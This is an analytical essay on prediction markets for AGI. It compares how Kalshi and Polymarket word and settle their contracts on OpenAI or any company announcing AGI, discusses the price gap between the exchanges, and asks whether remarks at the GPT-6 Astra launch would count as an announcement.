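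The 2024 election produced much more data, though mainly about how large the stakes should be. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 in the presidential race for real-money markets without a betting limit. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and the poll-based models scored 0.241 or worse. These results seem to favour bigger stakes, but *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports the opposite order from Clinton and Huang's analysis of more than 2,500 markets. Predictions beat chance in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

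The two studies measured different things. A presidential race has one winner, so the markets that gave Trump the highest odds scored best, whether through insight or luck. Clinton and Huang's count covers many contracts, presumably including obscure ones with little trading. Crane and Strumpf also found that using real money didn't make thinly traded markets accurate. Kalshi's 24 contracts on House districts drew under $250,000 in total and did worse than FiveThirtyEight's model, scoring 0.241 against 0.192 (lower is better). AGI markets also tend to be thinly traded, so the amount of attention they get may matter more than whether they use real money.

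Manifold briefly offered cash markets alongside its play-money ones. In April 2025, selected markets had a second version that used "sweepcash", and winners could exchange each unit for a dollar, less a 5% fee. By spring 2026, the site offered new users only mana, its play money. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment in the cash markets and got broadly similar results, with the random bets still affecting prices. The experiment tested how well traders correct a distorted price, so it doesn't show which version forecast better.

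None of these studies involved an event years away whose definition was in dispute. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that the reliability of a price depends on the subject and on how long the contract has left. Prices in political markets stayed too close to 50%, while those in short-term weather markets were too far from it. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence that a price for AGI in 2036 is reliable.

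The case for play money is also weaker here, because it depends on good forecasters gradually gaining influence. RemNi's markets for 2024 and 2025 both resolved No, so everyone who had bet against AGI won mana. A trader with a good sense of timing won no more per share than one who always bets No.

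## Real-money contracts on an AGI announcement at Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket ask only whether a company says it has built AGI, which avoids the question that troubled Manifold's moderators, whether a given AI really is AGI. Someone still has to decide which statements count as an announcement. In September 2026 OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but didn't formally declare that the company had achieved AGI. Whether that counts depends on the contract.

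### Three wordings

Kalshi's OpenAI contract pays if the company announces "that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and only OpenAI itself counts as a source. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's contracts, reproduces the one-sentence rule on its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Kalshi doesn't define AGI in this rule or say whether the announcement has to be a press release or could be a remark on a podcast.

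The rule for any company, copied in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, is much stricter. The company must "officially" announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and must say so outright. Kalshi excludes the terms "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI". The company can be public or private, but at least two of the news organisations on Kalshi's list must have covered its finances or corporate profile, so an announcement by a newly created firm would not be enough.

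Polymarket's contract pays if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but Polymarket also uses "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the contract a C for how clearly its rules determine the outcome, partly because they list more than one source but don't specify which prevails if the sources conflict.

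### Who settles them

Kalshi settles its own contracts. In its terms for a different AI contract, it reserves the right to review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before paying out. Under a 2024 rule change, if missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi decides how to divide the money fairly between the two sides. Holders of Yes might therefore receive something between nothing and a dollar per contract if an announcement is sufficiently ambiguous.

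Polymarket hands the decision to an outside system run on UMA, a separate cryptocurrency token. Someone on an approved list proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, usually two hours, it stands. After repeated challenges, UMA holders vote on the question, with one vote per token staked. Voters on the losing side forfeit a little of their stake, so every voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote.

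Such a vote can contradict news reports. In 2025 UMA holders ruled that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit by a certain date, even though the contract relied on credible reporting and many news outlets had described his outfit as a suit. The word "announces" in an AGI contract can cause a similar dispute.

Another problem is that OpenAI's own staff control the outcome. Kalshi bans trading by anyone with material inside information and by employees of the sources it uses to verify an outcome. For the any-company contract, those sources include the company making the announcement. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An insider could have won very little money on the AGI contracts, though.

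### How much money is at stake

By early June 2026, trading on Polymarket's AGI contract had totaled about $78,000. By contrast, bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025, according to The Information. Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June had drawn $1.8 million on Anthropic alone.

Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, which displays Polymarket's public trading records, showed 504 traders in June and $9,139 of liquidity, roughly the money behind offers to buy and sell. The records list eleven trades over about six days, for some 330 contracts in total, which would pay out about $330 if all of them won.

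Each of the eleven trades involved one of the same two accounts. The first was selling Yes at 13 cents. The other was selling No at 88 cents, which is equivalent to offering 12 cents for Yes. The spread of about one cent mostly reflected these two standing offers, though a spread that narrow is normally a sign of a healthy market. If either trader had withdrawn, the quoted probability could have changed by several points without any news about OpenAI.

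Interest had also fallen since the previous year's contract. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* covers that contract, which had the same wording and drew $358,000 in volume from about 1,000 traders. Some of that volume came from people closing their positions at the end, when Yes cost a tenth of a cent. One such trade was worth $1,750, more than five times the maximum payout from the eleven June trades.

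### OpenAI's reasons to announce

For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to be careful with the word. Under the version agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have reviewed any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed it. An announcement could have saved OpenAI a lot of money, but it would also have invited a dispute with its most important partner.

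*Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that that arrangement ended in April 2026. OpenAI no longer gains anything under the contract by formally declaring AGI. Its executives also risk less by using the word loosely, since Microsoft's lawyers have no reason to scrutinize their interviews. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it that way, though such talk won't help with the growing backlash against AI.

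The end of the clause should have made a formal announcement less likely and vague remarks more likely. That ought to lower the price of Yes most in contracts with strict wording, and it might even raise the price in a contract under which an executive's remark can count.

### The same deadline on two exchanges

In mid-June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 5% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, while Polymarket's traders gave it 13%. The two contracts had the same deadline and covered nearly the same event, so they allow the closest available comparison of the two exchanges.

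The wording could explain the gap if traders thought there was about an 8% chance of a statement that only Polymarket would accept. That estimate wouldn't be unreasonable, given what happened in September. But the wording had always differed, and the prices were closer in late 2025, when The Information found both exchanges between 11% and 15% for the same event. Kalshi's price was still 15% in April 2026.

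Some fall after April was to be expected, because OpenAI had less time left. If the chance of an announcement was spread evenly over the rest of the year, a price of 15% with 8.5 months to go should have become, with 6.5 months to go,

$$1-(1-0.15)^{6.5/8.5}\approx 12\%$$

Polymarket's price was close to that in June, so Kalshi's is the one that needs explaining. Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2030 barely changed, going from 44% in April to 45% in June, which counts against the obvious explanation, the end of the Microsoft clause. Traders who thought OpenAI no longer had a good reason to announce should have marked down that contract too. They may have expected the same announcement to come later, but it is at least as likely that a few people sold the 2027 contract and nobody bothered to push the price back up.

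Someone could have tried to profit from the gap by buying Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for 88. The pair costs 93 cents and pays $1 if both exchanges settle the same way, a return of about 7.5% in half a year before fees. But if Polymarket accepts a statement that Kalshi rejects, both halves lose. Call the chance of that *q*, and the chance of the reverse, in which both halves win, *r*. The expected profit per pair, in dollars, is

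$$0.07 - q + r$$

If *r* is negligible, a 7% chance of a mismatch wipes out the expected profit. Even a trader who thought the risk was zero might have struggled to find a thousand contracts at those prices, and a thousand pairs would have made only $70, probably too little for most people to open accounts on two exchanges.

Prices on the two exchanges are close when a contract attracts more attention and the event is easier to recognise. Their prices on SpaceX's stock-market listing, for example, stayed within a point or two of each other. Nobody has to interpret a speech to tell whether a company's shares have started trading. The eight-point gap on AGI therefore looks more like the result of a small market and an ambiguous event than a sign that Kalshi's traders are generally more sceptical than Polymarket's.

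### OpenAI or any company

The odds depend much more on which company has to make the announcement than on which exchange lists the contract. In June 2026 Kalshi's traders put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 45% for OpenAI and 71% for any company. The cost of tying up money can account for only a point or two of that difference.

OpenAI is itself a company, so the extra 26 points should be the chance that OpenAI stays silent and some other company announces. Traders gave OpenAI a 55% chance of staying silent. In those cases, they must have thought that another company would announce AGI nearly half the time:

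$$\frac{71\%-45\%}{100\%-45\%}\approx 47\%$$

This is, if anything, an underestimate, because Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI has a stricter rule than its contract on OpenAI. A loosely worded statement from OpenAI might therefore settle only the OpenAI contract, and other companies would then have to account for more of the 71%.

The 47% doesn't require much confidence in any one of OpenAI's competitors. Five companies that each had an independent 12% chance of announcing would give the same figure. Many more than five companies meet Kalshi's conditions, and the one that announces doesn't need to have the best AI. It could be a struggling company that wants attention. The 71% is best read as a forecast about the company most willing to announce AGI, which is one reason it is so much higher than the 42% or so that Metaculus's forecasters gave general AI by the same date.

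For the other deadlines in this ladder, Solflare's copy from early June lists a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, these prices imply a 19% chance that one will do so that year. If 2029 also passes without an announcement, the chance for 2030 is only 7%. This drop is odd because AI will presumably be better in 2030 than in 2029. The simplest explanation is that few people trade the last contract, though traders may instead expect the term "AGI" to go out of fashion.

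### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

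When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes or no. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, referring to the Microsoft deal, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just dismissed the term, but Siegler noticed that Altman too was suggesting people might look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived.

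Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang's post was his third such declaration, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that standard this time.

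The table gives the most natural reading of each contract.

| Statement | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Probably not | No | Arguable |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Huang says Astra has achieved AGI | No | No | No |

Huang's post is the easiest to rule out. He doesn't represent OpenAI and wasn't claiming that Nvidia had achieved AGI, so the post doesn't qualify even under the rule that covers any company.

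Brockman's stated belief comes much closer to meeting Kalshi's terms. "Reached" is one of the four verbs in Kalshi's rule for any company, and he was speaking as OpenAI's president at OpenAI's own briefing. But the rule also requires an official announcement, and a personal belief isn't one, especially since Brockman had just passed up a chance to make it formal. The shorter rule for OpenAI leaves more room for argument, but Kalshi would have to verify the outcome from OpenAI, and Brockman's answer gave it little to verify.

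A holder of Yes on Polymarket has a reasonable case, because Brockman is clearly an official representative and Polymarket doesn't exclude any phrases or require a formal declaration. But he hedged, and telling users to decide for themselves is an odd way to announce something. Credible reporting wouldn't settle it either. Fried wrote that Brockman thought the launch "could eventually be seen" as AGI's arrival. Siegler asked whether AGI was here and answered "yes", changed that to "yes-ish" in the next paragraph, and later called the remarks a declaration. Given reports like these, UMA's voters would probably have chosen No, but someone holding Yes at 13 cents had good reason to hope for a dispute.

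There is no public report that Kalshi or Polymarket settled any of the three contracts because of these statements, or that anyone formally challenged an outcome. The last known prices are from June, more than two months before the launch, so it is also unclear how traders reacted.

Share prices are a poor substitute for a contract on AGI. On 8 September, the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% and CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors were responding to OpenAI having the best model again after about a year behind. That would be good for its suppliers whether or not anyone called the model AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates would be a better signal, since they should rise if investors expect AI to speed up economic growth. He saw little sign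 that Astra had raised them.
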